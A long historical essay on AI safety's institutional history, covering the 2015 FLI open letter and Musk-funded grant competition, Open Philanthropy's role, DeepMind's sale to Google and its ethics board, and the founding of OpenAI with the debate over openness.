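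The early signatures on the open letter are more informative, and include those of Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the three leading figures in deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress in AI. Another LessWrong reader was impressed to see their names. None of the three is on the conference's list of participants.

Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, listed 15 outlets that had covered the letter. Some of the headlines had little to do with its text. The BBC's was "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for more research and had pledged nothing. The Guardian was closer, with a headline about a call for research to avoid AI "pitfalls". Musk's donation a few days later produced wilder ones:

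- "Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising", in The Christian Science Monitor (2015).
- "Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet", on the technology site Engadget. Skynet is the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

These reporters described the letter unfairly, but they were less unfair to the people behind it. The press mostly reported what FLI and Musk, its best-known supporter, believed. The Christian Science Monitor quoted FLI's stated purpose, to "mitigate existential risks facing humanity", and Musk had compared AI to a demon three months earlier. But Tegmark and his colleagues had written the letter so that people could sign it without believing any of this.

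### Musk's $10 million

On 15 January, Musk announced that he was giving $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes his explanation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he was giving the money because he agreed with them. Most of it was for technical research and the rest for fields such as economics, law and policy. FLI was to run the programme, and in July it chose 37 research teams.

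*2015: An Amazing Year in Review* (Conn, 2015), FLI's own account, places Musk's announcement at the end of the conference. The press release and CSER's notice both date from ten days later, so Musk may have told the participants privately before he told the public.

Soares also thought Musk gave because he was impressed by how quickly AI researchers were taking up the problem. This can explain the timing of the gift better than the motive, because Musk had publicly recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and already advised both CSER and FLI. The conference and the letter gave him a list of respected scientists to point to and a programme to fund.

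### Evidence that researchers changed their minds

Conn claimed that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, but that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed the letter. She implied that the meeting had changed their minds, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that they attended and signed.

The photograph and the participant list both document who attended. The people who accepted the invitation were not a neutral sample. Russell had co-written the April 2014 newspaper article, Selman and Horvitz had chaired the AAAI's panel on the long-term future of AI six years earlier, and Legg and Hassabis had known MIRI or FHI for years. There is no record of anyone asking the participants for their views before and after the meeting.

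Most of the AI researchers who attended signed the letter. A few speakers and panellists are missing from the early signatories printed in *AI Magazine*, including Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), and the economists Robin Hanson and Andrew McAfee, though they may have signed later. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio signed without attending. Signing showed support for more research on making AI reliable and useful, which few researchers would oppose. People who didn't fear superintelligence, such as Etzioni, could therefore sign too.

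Later work on safety would be the best evidence that the meeting influenced researchers, and there was some. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists a paper on systems that people can safely interrupt, by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind researcher who had been at the conference. Orseau had already been writing about the theory of general AI for years. Russell and Selman became research advisers to MIRI in the summer of 2015, but both had been interested in the risks of general AI since before FLI existed. Dietterich is perhaps the most likely to have been influenced by the meeting, though he also won one of FLI's grants, which gave him another reason to take up the subject.

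Soares also cited the AAAI's first workshop on safety and ethics as a sign that the field was taking notice. The workshop took place later that January, but MIRI's paper for it dated from 2014, so the organisers must have planned it before the Puerto Rico meeting.

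## 2015: how the first AI safety grants were awarded

In the first half of 2015, FLI held an open competition for research grants to distribute the money that Musk had promised in January. It received nearly 300 applications and on 1 July named 37 winning projects that would share about $7 million. Musk's share of this round was capped at $6 million, and Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000. Researchers anywhere in the world could apply, whereas earlier donors to AI safety had mostly supported a few institutes such as MIRI and FHI.

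### The call for proposals

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call for grant applications on 22 January, according to its *Grants Timeline* (2015). Applicants had until 1 March to submit a short summary, a rough budget and a CV. FLI would then invite the best applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts would review these proposals confidentially, and a panel of scientists would rank them.

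The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) describes project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for small teams, lasting up to three years. A centre grant, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would set up a research centre on AI policy. The institute expected about half the money to go to computer science, a fifth to policy, and the rest to education and to law, ethics and economics. It would judge proposals by their expected benefit per dollar.

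FLI excluded research that only made AI more capable. It gave priority to work that would still be useful if AI became far more capable, but it accepted work on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps towards long-term ones. It also wanted to fund research that nobody else would. It told applicants that a good candidate for an FLI grant would generally be a poor one for the National Science Foundation (NSF) or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

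The Future of Life Institute (FLI) foresaw that some scientists would relabel what they were already doing. FLI's *An International Request for Proposals* addresses whether an applicant may "repackage" a mainstream research programme to suit the call. FLI called this "fishing for money". It would refuse such proposals, and if it funded one by mistake, it would not renew the grant. The rule was hard to apply because almost any work on reliable software could count as a first step towards controlling a much more powerful system.

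### From 300 applications to 37 grants

On 30 March, Tegmark (2015) announced in *AI grant results* that about 300 groups had applied for a total of about $100 million. FLI had enough money to fund about 6 per cent of that. It invited roughly the strongest quarter of the applicants, about 75, to submit full proposals, and about half of those won a grant.

Open Philanthropy, which had listed AI among its priority causes in March 2015, followed the competition from the start. It described its role in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Its programme officer Howie Lempel read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser, and they concluded that with $6 million FLI would have to reject a number of promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI it planned to recommend a grant of at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the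 panel's final meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

Another reason for Open Philanthropy was that this was the field's first formal call for proposals, and Lempel and his colleagues didn't want talented scientists to be rejected and lose interest in the subject. They also wanted a wide range of approaches, since nobody knew which would matter for AI systems that did not yet exist.

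### Why the $6 million was hard to spend

FLI had to spend Musk's money at a rate of $2 million a year for three years, which made the shortage worse. Applicants could ask for one, two or three years of funding, and they generally wanted the same amount each year. FLI could therefore use the whole $6 million only if every grant lasted three years.

The first year was the bottleneck, because all the projects were due to start in September 2015. A dollar for a one-year project used up a dollar of the first year's allowance. The same dollar could have been the first instalment of a three-year grant worth $3, so FLI lost the use of $2. A dollar for a two-year project took 50 cents from the first year, which could have started a three-year grant worth $1.50, so FLI lost the use of 50 cents. If FLI spent its full allowance in the first year, then:

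unspendable money = 2 × (total for one-year projects) + ½ × (total for two-year projects)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the panel wanted to give $500,000 to one-year projects and $600,000 to two-year projects, and to spend as much as it could of the rest on three-year projects:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year projects | $0.5m | – | – | $0.5m |
| Two-year projects | $0.3m | $0.3m | – | $0.6m |
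| Three-year projects | $1.2m | $1.2m | $1.2m | $3.6m |
| Spent | $2.0m | $1.5m | $1.2m | $4.7m |
| Left over | $0 | $0.5m | $0.8m | $1.3m |

FLI would have turned good applicants away with $1.3 million still in the fund.

A second donor without the same condition could solve this by paying for the short projects. In the example, $1.1 million from Open Philanthropy would cover all of them, and FLI could then commit Musk's entire $6 million to three-year projects. The total would rise from $4.7 million to $7.1 million, so each dollar from Open Philanthropy would add more than two dollars of research funding.

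Lempel also asked some applicants to spread short projects over a longer period, and many agreed. If the one-year projects in the example took three years at the same total cost, the unspendable sum would fall from $1.3 million to $0.3 million, even without a second donor. Open Philanthropy later estimated that about ten projects would have lost something if he had not helped design their budgets.

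The condition also required FLI to issue its multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants, which made it harder for the winning researchers to plan their hiring and get their universities to approve it.

### Amodei and the choice of projects

In return for its money, Open Philanthropy hoped to have more say in the competition than an outsider would normally get. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes how it used that influence. Amodei, who had questioned Tallinn about AI risk alongside Karnofsky in 2011, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 of the first-round proposals, and 10 of them advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the 10 would have advanced without him. Four of the 10 won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either rejected or withdrawn.

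Lempel and Daniel Dewey of FHI, who helped FLI run the competition, took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's advice had been good. Four in ten is a little below the success rate for all the finalists, which was about one in two, but it is still respectable for proposals that the other first-round reviewers would probably have turned down. However, Amodei sat on the panel, so its approval may not be an independent check on his judgement.

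The effect of the money itself is easier to estimate. When Open Philanthropy decided to recommend its grant, about eight of the 37 projects that eventually won were below the funding cutoff. Some of the eight might have won without Open Philanthropy's money, because FLI could have cut other grants to make room for them.

### What FLI paid for

Bostrom received by far the largest grant, $1.5 million for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. It was the only grant for a centre and took about a fifth of the money, the share FLI had planned for policy. Business Insider's *These are the research projects Elon Musk is funding* says the centre aimed to create policies that governments, industry leaders and others would enforce, to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits.

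The centre became known as the Strategic AI Research Centre and operated largely as part of FHI. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey of the field's spending, lists it as an FHI project and counts FHI and the centre together as the only large group working on AI strategy. FLI's biggest grant thus expanded an institute that had worked on the subject for a decade.

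Most of the other grants went to university computer scientists. Several of them were trying to get machines to learn what people value, as one way to avoid having to write down the right goals in advance. A program can infer people's preferences from their choices, but existing methods assumed that people always choose what is best for them. If someone put off a tax return, such a program would infer that the person didn't want it done. Owain Evans at Oxford proposed methods that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and poor planning. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, proposed to study systems that act as a human supervisor would have acted if involved. Having a person approve every decision is safe but slow, and he wanted to keep the safety without the delay. Russell also won a grant for work on learning human values.

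FLI also backed both sides of a disagreement about method. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI won a grant to build simple mathematical models of safe agents, including corrigible ones. A project at Cambridge was to write software that could reason about its own successors, which runs into the Gödel problem MIRI was working on. The Swiss laboratory IDSIA proposed to avoid mathematical proofs altogether. In its summary in FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, IDSIA argued that such proofs depend on unrealistic assumptions about the world. It preferred a machine that changes itself in very small, reversible steps and keeps only the changes that experience supports.

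Other winners worked on failures that could occur in much simpler systems. Dietterich of the AAAI studied "unknown unknowns", situations a system's designers had not anticipated. His programs were meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, act cautiously and request human help. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon wanted robots that could explain their decisions. Outside computer science, Heather Roff studied how people could keep meaningful control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Webb of Stanford studied AI's effects on the economy.

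Some grants were very small. AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about when human-level AI might arrive, received $49,310. Together with $8,700 from FHI, this paid for one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, received $111,757, and its summer programme for students, SPARC, received $88,050. Open Philanthropy later gave money to both. Jacob Steinhardt, the Stanford researcher who had applied for the SPARC grant, ran a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2016 with support from the programme, and Open Philanthropy thought it had helped the field.

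Many of the winners were already familiar with the subject. The Future of Life Institute lists at least ten of them, including Russell, Dietterich, Roff and Evans, in the group photograph from Puerto Rico. Open Philanthropy disclosed several friendships and past working relationships between its staff and the people running or entering the competition.

### Complaints about the process

Open Philanthropy was happy with the result and impressed by how quickly FLI had worked, but it also published a list of problems. It probably didn't exaggerate them, since it shared some of the blame and FLI's staff read the account before it came out.

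FLI was working with Open Philanthropy to choose the best projects, which gave it reason to point out weak proposals, but it was also asking Open Philanthropy for money, which gave it reason to make the whole set look strong. Before inviting the finalists, FLI asked how much Open Philanthropy was likely to give and passed on an estimate, based on a poll of its reviewers, of how many proposals were high quality. Lempel's team then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied. FLI did hand over every proposal and all the panel's written reports, so Open Philanthropy could check for itself.

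Applicants had different complaints, mostly about money:

- FLI would pay overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for its general running costs, of at most 15 per cent. Some applicants didn't know whether they were supposed to negotiate this with their universities, or when.
- The call had put project grants at $100,000 to $500,000, but FLI later told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000. The advice came from first-round reviewers, and FLI did not explain it well.
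- Some applicants were unsure what kinds of research were eligible, and some worried about who was on the panel.

The advice about budgets may have done the most damage. Scientists had to decide whether to write up to 15 pages for a fairly small chance of a fairly small grant. Several told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, though none of them did. Other strong applicants from leading institutions did withdraw between the two rounds, and Open Philanthropy had no chance to ask them why. It suspected that these withdrawals partly explained why the winning projects included so little work on deep learning, the fastest-moving part of AI.

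The grants were small. Many of the three-year projects received an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student. FLI had chosen to fund more projects with less money each, which brought more scientists into the field but left few of them able to hire anyone to work on safety full time.

The last problem was the press release, which Open Philanthropy had expected more time to check. It had not told FLI this and did not know when FLI meant to publish. It called the resulting misunderstanding "relatively significant" and said the mistake was its own. Its grant was not yet final when FLI announced the winners on 1 July; Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates the award to August. The misunderstanding did no lasting harm, as Open Philanthropy later gave FLI another $100,000, mainly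 to run a second competition.

### What difference the grants made

According to the Malay Mail (2015), Tegmark told reporters that all earlier investment had gone into making AI more intelligent and that the grants were the first investment in managing it wisely. That is an exaggeration, since MIRI and FHI had been spending donors' money on the problem for years, but nobody had offered mainstream scientists money for this work on such a scale.

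By April 2017, after a year and a half of research, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops from the programme. Neither number is strong evidence of the programme's effect. The papers average little more than one per project, and the total doesn't show how many the researchers would have written without the grants. The workshop count includes those that grantees only took part in. Comparing grantees with the finalists who narrowly missed a grant would give better evidence, because they were similar scientists with similar ideas, but Open Philanthropy did not make that comparison.

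Instead, it relied on the judgement of Lempel and Dewey. Dewey had joined Open Philanthropy by then, so one of the two people assessing the competition had helped to run it. They sorted most of the projects into groups:

| Number of projects | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the competition |
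| 6, on policy and strategy | At least some would probably have happened anyway, and it would probably not have funded them |
| 8, by people or groups in effective altruism | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| 2, for the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC | Likely to be valuable |

Open Philanthropy had not studied the projects in depth and had little confidence in these ratings. If the ratings are roughly right, funding the group of nine was the competition's clearest achievement. The eight grants within effective altruism probably changed much less, since people already worried about AI would have looked for other ways to work on it.

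Open Philanthropy had also become somewhat more worried that some researchers had described their proposals as AI safety and then carried on with work they would have done anyway. It named no one, so it is impossible to say how common this was. FLI had promised to cut off such projects at the yearly renewal, but to identify them it would have had to know what a scientist would have done without the grant. FLI now puts the round at $6.5 million rather than the $7 million it announced. Reduced or cancelled renewals could explain the gap, but so could a difference in accounting.

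The same uncertainty affects the figures for the field's growth. According to a survey published by AI Impacts, spending on AI safety rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The 2016 figure is based on the assumption that FLI's grantees spent 37 per cent of their money that year, which would be more than a third of the total. But the survey leaves out research on verification and control by people outside the AI safety community, so a Stanford project on reliable software counts if FLI funds it but not if the NSF does. The growth in 2016 included existing research newly classed as AI safety as well as new research.

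The competition may also have influenced what governments funded. Russell persuaded the NSF to include language similar to FLI's in a call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves. An NSF programme director had contacted him partly because of the January open letter, so the letter deserves at least some of the credit, but Open Philanthropy did not know whether the competition had played any part. It had even less evidence of a link to DARPA's programme on "explainable" AI. The subject was close to Veloso's, but Open Philanthropy had no specific evidence that her work had led to the programme.

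Open Philanthropy's contribution looks modest but useful. Of the eight projects that had been below the funding cutoff, six had gone fairly well after a year and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy thought its money had added relatively little to the competition's wider benefits, since FLI would have held the competition anyway. Lempel believed taking part had been worth the $1,186,000, but he was less sure it had been worth his time.

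For a few of the winners, the grants were a step towards much larger ones. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy gave Russell $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*). That was almost as much as Musk's share of the 2015 round. Russell was already a leading figure in the field and might have raised the money without FLI. Smaller projects had less to fall back on. The multi-year grants were due to end in August 2018, and the survey warned of a "funding cliff" that year. FLI did hold a second round, giving $276,000 to Marcus Hutter in Australia for a mathematical study of the control problem and $250,000 to Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford for work on safe learning.

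## DeepMind, Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI, 2014–2015

While FLI was distributing Musk's money to academics, Musk was helping to plan a laboratory that would try to build general AI. The laboratory, OpenAI, opened in December 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. Its founders believed that advanced AI could be very dangerous and that nobody could prevent its development. They wanted someone other than Google, which had bought DeepMind in January 2014, to build it first.

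Much of the founders' correspondence is now public because Musk later sued OpenAI, in a case that went to trial in 2026. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists exhibits dating back to 2015, and *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, combines messages from the court file and OpenAI's website. Lawyers and litigants selected these messages, so there are gaps, but they show what the founders told each other at the time. The evidence on DeepMind is mostly later testimony. *Ego, fear and money*, by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) for the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 80 people, eight years or more after many of the events.

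### How DeepMind found its investors

DeepMind's founders knew people at MIRI and FHI before they had a company, and in 2010 these contacts helped them find their first major investor. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel at a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. According to a longer text of the same article, ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), one of Hassabis's two partners had met Yudkowsky years earlier and got the three founders speaking slots at the Singularity Summit, which ensured an invitation to the party. Hassabis talked to Thiel about chess, and Thiel invited the founders back the next day to pitch. He and his firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million.

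Hassabis met Musk about two years later, at a conference that Thiel's investment fund had organised. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not thought of that, according to Metz and colleagues, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

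Jaan Tallinn's involvement with DeepMind is harder to document. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, lists him as one of the company's owners and Bostrom as an adviser. A database entry is weak evidence, but the investment would fit Tallinn's other activities. If he did invest, a main donor to MIRI, CSER and FLI also had a stake in a company trying to build the technology those groups warned about.

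DeepMind's founders saw no contradiction in this, because they believed their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build general AI. Suleyman said the goal was to reduce the harms without stopping the technology. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Hassabis as someone who thinks of himself as a pure scientist trying to understand reality. According to the post, he also identifies with Ender Wiggin, the hero of a science-fiction novel, and wants a pivotal part in the meeting of two kinds of intelligence. The reviewer sees some tension between these aims.

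### The sale to Google and the ethics board

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind when large companies started to compete for researchers. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto auctioned themselves. DeepMind dropped out of the bidding early, and Google hired the three for $44 million. One of the students was Ilya Sutskever, who later left Google for OpenAI.

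Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Google accepted them and offered $650 million. If this account is right, the founders gave up money to get safeguards, which is good evidence that they took the risk seriously. It is weaker evidence about whether the safeguards would work once Google owned the company.

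DeepMind and Google would not say who was on the ethics board or what it discussed. After the sale on 26 January 2014, the Guardian asked repeatedly and got one answer on the record, according to an article reposted as *Deep Mind* (2018). At a press conference in January 2016, Hassabis said, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well".

The board had met five months earlier, on 14 August 2015, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. ABS News Service's text lists Musk, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studied existential risk, among those present. Three of Google's leaders, Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Eric Schmidt, also attended, so the meeting included the people in charge of the company the board was meant to watch.

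DeepMind's founders said at the meeting that they were pressing ahead and knew the technology carried serious risks. In a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", Suleyman predicted that AI would spread disinformation and replace so many jobs that the public would turn on Google. He wanted Google to share its wealth through a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt thought the worries were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

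The board never met again, according to the same account. Hassabis was therefore right in January 2016 that the board had convened, but it is hard to see what was progressing. The New York Times relied on three people familiar with the meeting, and no minutes are public, so members may have kept in touch in other ways. In 2017 DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after Google raised their pay.

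### Altman's proposal

Altman wrote about the danger for some months before he suggested a laboratory. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), a blog post, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. *Machine intelligence, part 2* (2015) argued that regulation was needed. He believed that superhuman machines were probably decades away, which was one reason so few people were discussing what to do about them.

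On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether his firm, Y Combinator, should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, while the researchers would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

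Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. It would start with seven to ten people and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. If it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funded Good Ventures. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

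Altman and Musk had been discussing an open letter on regulation, and Altman now suggested holding it back until the laboratory was under way. He could then present it as the result of thinking about what limits the world needed, and Musk wouldn't have to sign it.

Later accounts give more weight to a quarrel between Musk and Page. Metz and colleagues describe them arguing by a fire pit at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page looked forward to people merging with machines and to many kinds of intelligence competing, with the best winning. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. Musk later called this "the last straw" and told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that OpenAI existed because Page did not take AI safety seriously enough.

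The dates don't quite fit this story, because if the party took place in July 2015, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan. A reader commenting on the *OpenAI Email Archives* points out that Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, puts the quarrel in 2013, so it could have been a motive. Either way, the May email shows that Altman was also worried about Google and made the first written proposal. The quarrel may explain why Musk was so receptive.

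### Recruiting the founders

A few weeks after the party, Musk and Altman had dinner with several researchers, including Dario Amodei, in a private room at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Amodei had just helped FLI choose its grants while advising Open Philanthropy. He was not among the founding members OpenAI announced in December.

The two most important people were Greg Brockman and Sutskever. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe and took the same job at OpenAI. Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, became research director. He had attended FLI's conference in Puerto Rico.

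By 20 November Altman wanted Sutskever to join him and Musk on the board, and the three would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". Musk disliked the plan because he wanted the laboratory to be independent of YC and thought an ordinary company with a non-profit beside it would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange during the lawsuit to show that Musk had questioned the non-profit structure from the beginning. He had, but only in a sentence or two, and he went on to support the non-profit. In 2017 the founders fell out over who would control a commercial version.

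After Brockman drafted an announcement, Musk told him on 22 November that they needed a much bigger number than $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. Musk said they should announce a commitment of $1 billion, and that he would cover whatever the other donors didn't provide.

OpenAI could not match its rivals' salaries and offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. Wojciech Zaremba joined OpenAI despite a verbal offer of about $1.25 million from Facebook's AI laboratory, according to an email Brockman wrote the following February. On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and was cornering people at the field's main conference. When Musk asked whether Sutskever had firmly agreed to join, Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. The next day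 OpenAI raised each founder's salary by $100,000 and asked each for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers.

### The launch and the billion dollars

In their launch statement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that human-level AI could bring enormous benefits, or enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly. They said nobody could predict when it would arrive, but that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). Yoshua Bengio, who had signed FLI's open letter in January, was one of its advisers.

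Two versions of this statement differ slightly. On OpenAI's website, the founders say AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". FLI posted a copy on the day of the launch in which the phrase ends "as is possible safely" (Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduces it in full). The original therefore probably included "safely", and someone removed it later. The word makes the commitment to openness considerably weaker.

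*How can we ensure AI benefits humanity?* (2015), an article reprinted by the World Economic Forum, mentions Musk's $10 million donation to FLI and presents OpenAI as an extension of his long-held views. OpenAI's other donors were Altman, Brockman, Hoffman, Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon Web Services, the Indian company Infosys and YC's research arm. Thiel had also supported the Singularity Institute and DeepMind.

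The donors had "committed $1 billion", according to the launch statement, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. As a non-profit, OpenAI received under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from everyone else, according to its own figures, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). The total is roughly $135 million, or about 14 per cent of the pledge.

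These numbers are hard to reconcile with Musk's promise to make up any shortfall, although they come from his opponent in court and the statement had warned that spending would be slow. The Tech Emails Files shows that Altman asked Musk in February 2016 for $20 million a year for three years, and Musk's contributions never reached that $60 million. Musk had written before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people, and the billion-dollar pledge helped with that whether or not anyone paid it.

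### The case for openness

The founders' main argument for sharing AI was that it would prevent any single company or person from controlling a machine far more capable than everyone else's. They argued that nothing could counteract such a machine if it malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands.

When OpenAI launched, the technology journalist Steven Levy asked Altman and Musk whether it would also help a Dr. Evil. Musk said they had debated the question at length. Altman answered that society already protects itself from bad people because most people are good and can act together, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He added that OpenAI would make anything it developed available to everyone.

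That goes further than his private plans. In June he had written that the founders would keep discussing what to open-source and what to withhold, and in November he had wanted the release of dangerous technology to require the board's approval. He may have been simplifying for the interview, but its readers would not have known that OpenAI was considering limits.

The argument holds only if the AIs are about equally capable, their owners can control them, and defending against an attack is not much harder than making one. Ordinary software often meets the first two conditions, but Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI might meet neither.

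### Scott Alexander's reply

Six days after the launch, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander took up this point on his blog, Slate Star Codex, which was popular with people interested in effective altruism and AI risk. *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) begins with a fable set in the 1920s, in which some members of the elite worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a bomb that anyone can make from parts of a Model T Ford, and they send every household the instructions. But a bomb that isn't built exactly right blows up the hemisphere.

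Alexander thought the founders should worry less about Dr. Evil than about Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother to test whether an AI is safe. Dr. Evil would at least be using the AI, and Alexander thought it would already be a great success if anyone could control the first superintelligence. He imagined Dr. Amoral racing Dr. Good, who tests a system until she is confident that it is safe. Dr. Amoral is faster without the testing, so the only hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and give her a large lead. She loses that lead if she publishes her designs, because Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on the machine while she is still testing it.

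He accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, since the main question would then be who owned it. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which a machine went from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human level within weeks. Tests on the weaker version would reveal little about the stronger one, and there would be no time to distribute the benefits. He also thought the dangers of concentrated ownership were much smaller than extinction, and went through them in turn:

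- One company might dominate AI, as Microsoft once dominated personal computing. But Apple and Google had outcompeted Microsoft, and people who wanted free software could use Linux.
- AI might make the rich richer. But software costs almost nothing to copy, and companies already give away some of the most complex programs in the world.
- A company might use AI to become too powerful. But governments break up and regulate companies long before they can rival the state.
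- A company might overtake the government before anyone could react. But this would require the very fast progress that makes sharing the research so dangerous.

The last reply is the most damaging to the founders' case, because the faster AI improves, the more they have to fear from both monopoly and openness. The reply about governments is weaker. Alexander assumed that officials would recognise a dangerous company in time and be willing to act, and the people he was criticising had good reason to doubt it. In his fable about a race, he also assumed that Dr. Amoral has the computers to run what he downloads. If only a few companies can afford the hardware, fewer people can use a published design than the fable suggests, though those companies may be the most worrying users.

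### Sutskever's email and Bostrom's paper

The founders discussed Alexander's post privately. On 2 January 2016, someone not named in the court file sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever.

Sutskever replied within the hour. He fairly summarised the objection that, if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, sharing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware to build unsafe AI. He did not dispute this, and wrote that "it will make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything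 was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup".

The email is good evidence that two of the founders did not see openness as a permanent principle three weeks after the launch, but weaker evidence that they had meant to mislead anyone. Altman's plans had allowed for exceptions to openness since June, and in March 2016 Brockman drafted a similar answer for a fact checker at Wired. He wrote that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term, but that later it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. He promised that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Neither Altman nor Brockman said who would decide when to stop publishing, or how outsiders could check that the benefits were reaching them.

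Bostrom analysed the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which the journal *Global Policy* published in 2017. He distinguished between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. In the short term, he expected more openness to be mostly beneficial. In the long term, he still favoured sharing safety techniques and goals, but he thought that sharing code and science could leave competitors closer together when advanced AI arrived. A team with a narrow lead might then lose it by adopting any safety measure that took time or made its system less capable. Like Sutskever, he could support publishing now and publishing less later, but he was concerned with the effect of openness on the race to develop advanced AI, whereas Sutskever valued it for attracting researchers.

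### A seat at the frontier, or another competitor

OpenAI's founders could reasonably say that warnings from outside had achieved little at Google. Musk had invested in DeepMind partly to keep an eye on it, and he lost his stake when Google bought the company. Through the ethics board, he got one afternoon with DeepMind's owners, who were unimpressed. If powerful AI was coming anyway, people who cared about safety would have more influence if they employed leading researchers and built leading systems.

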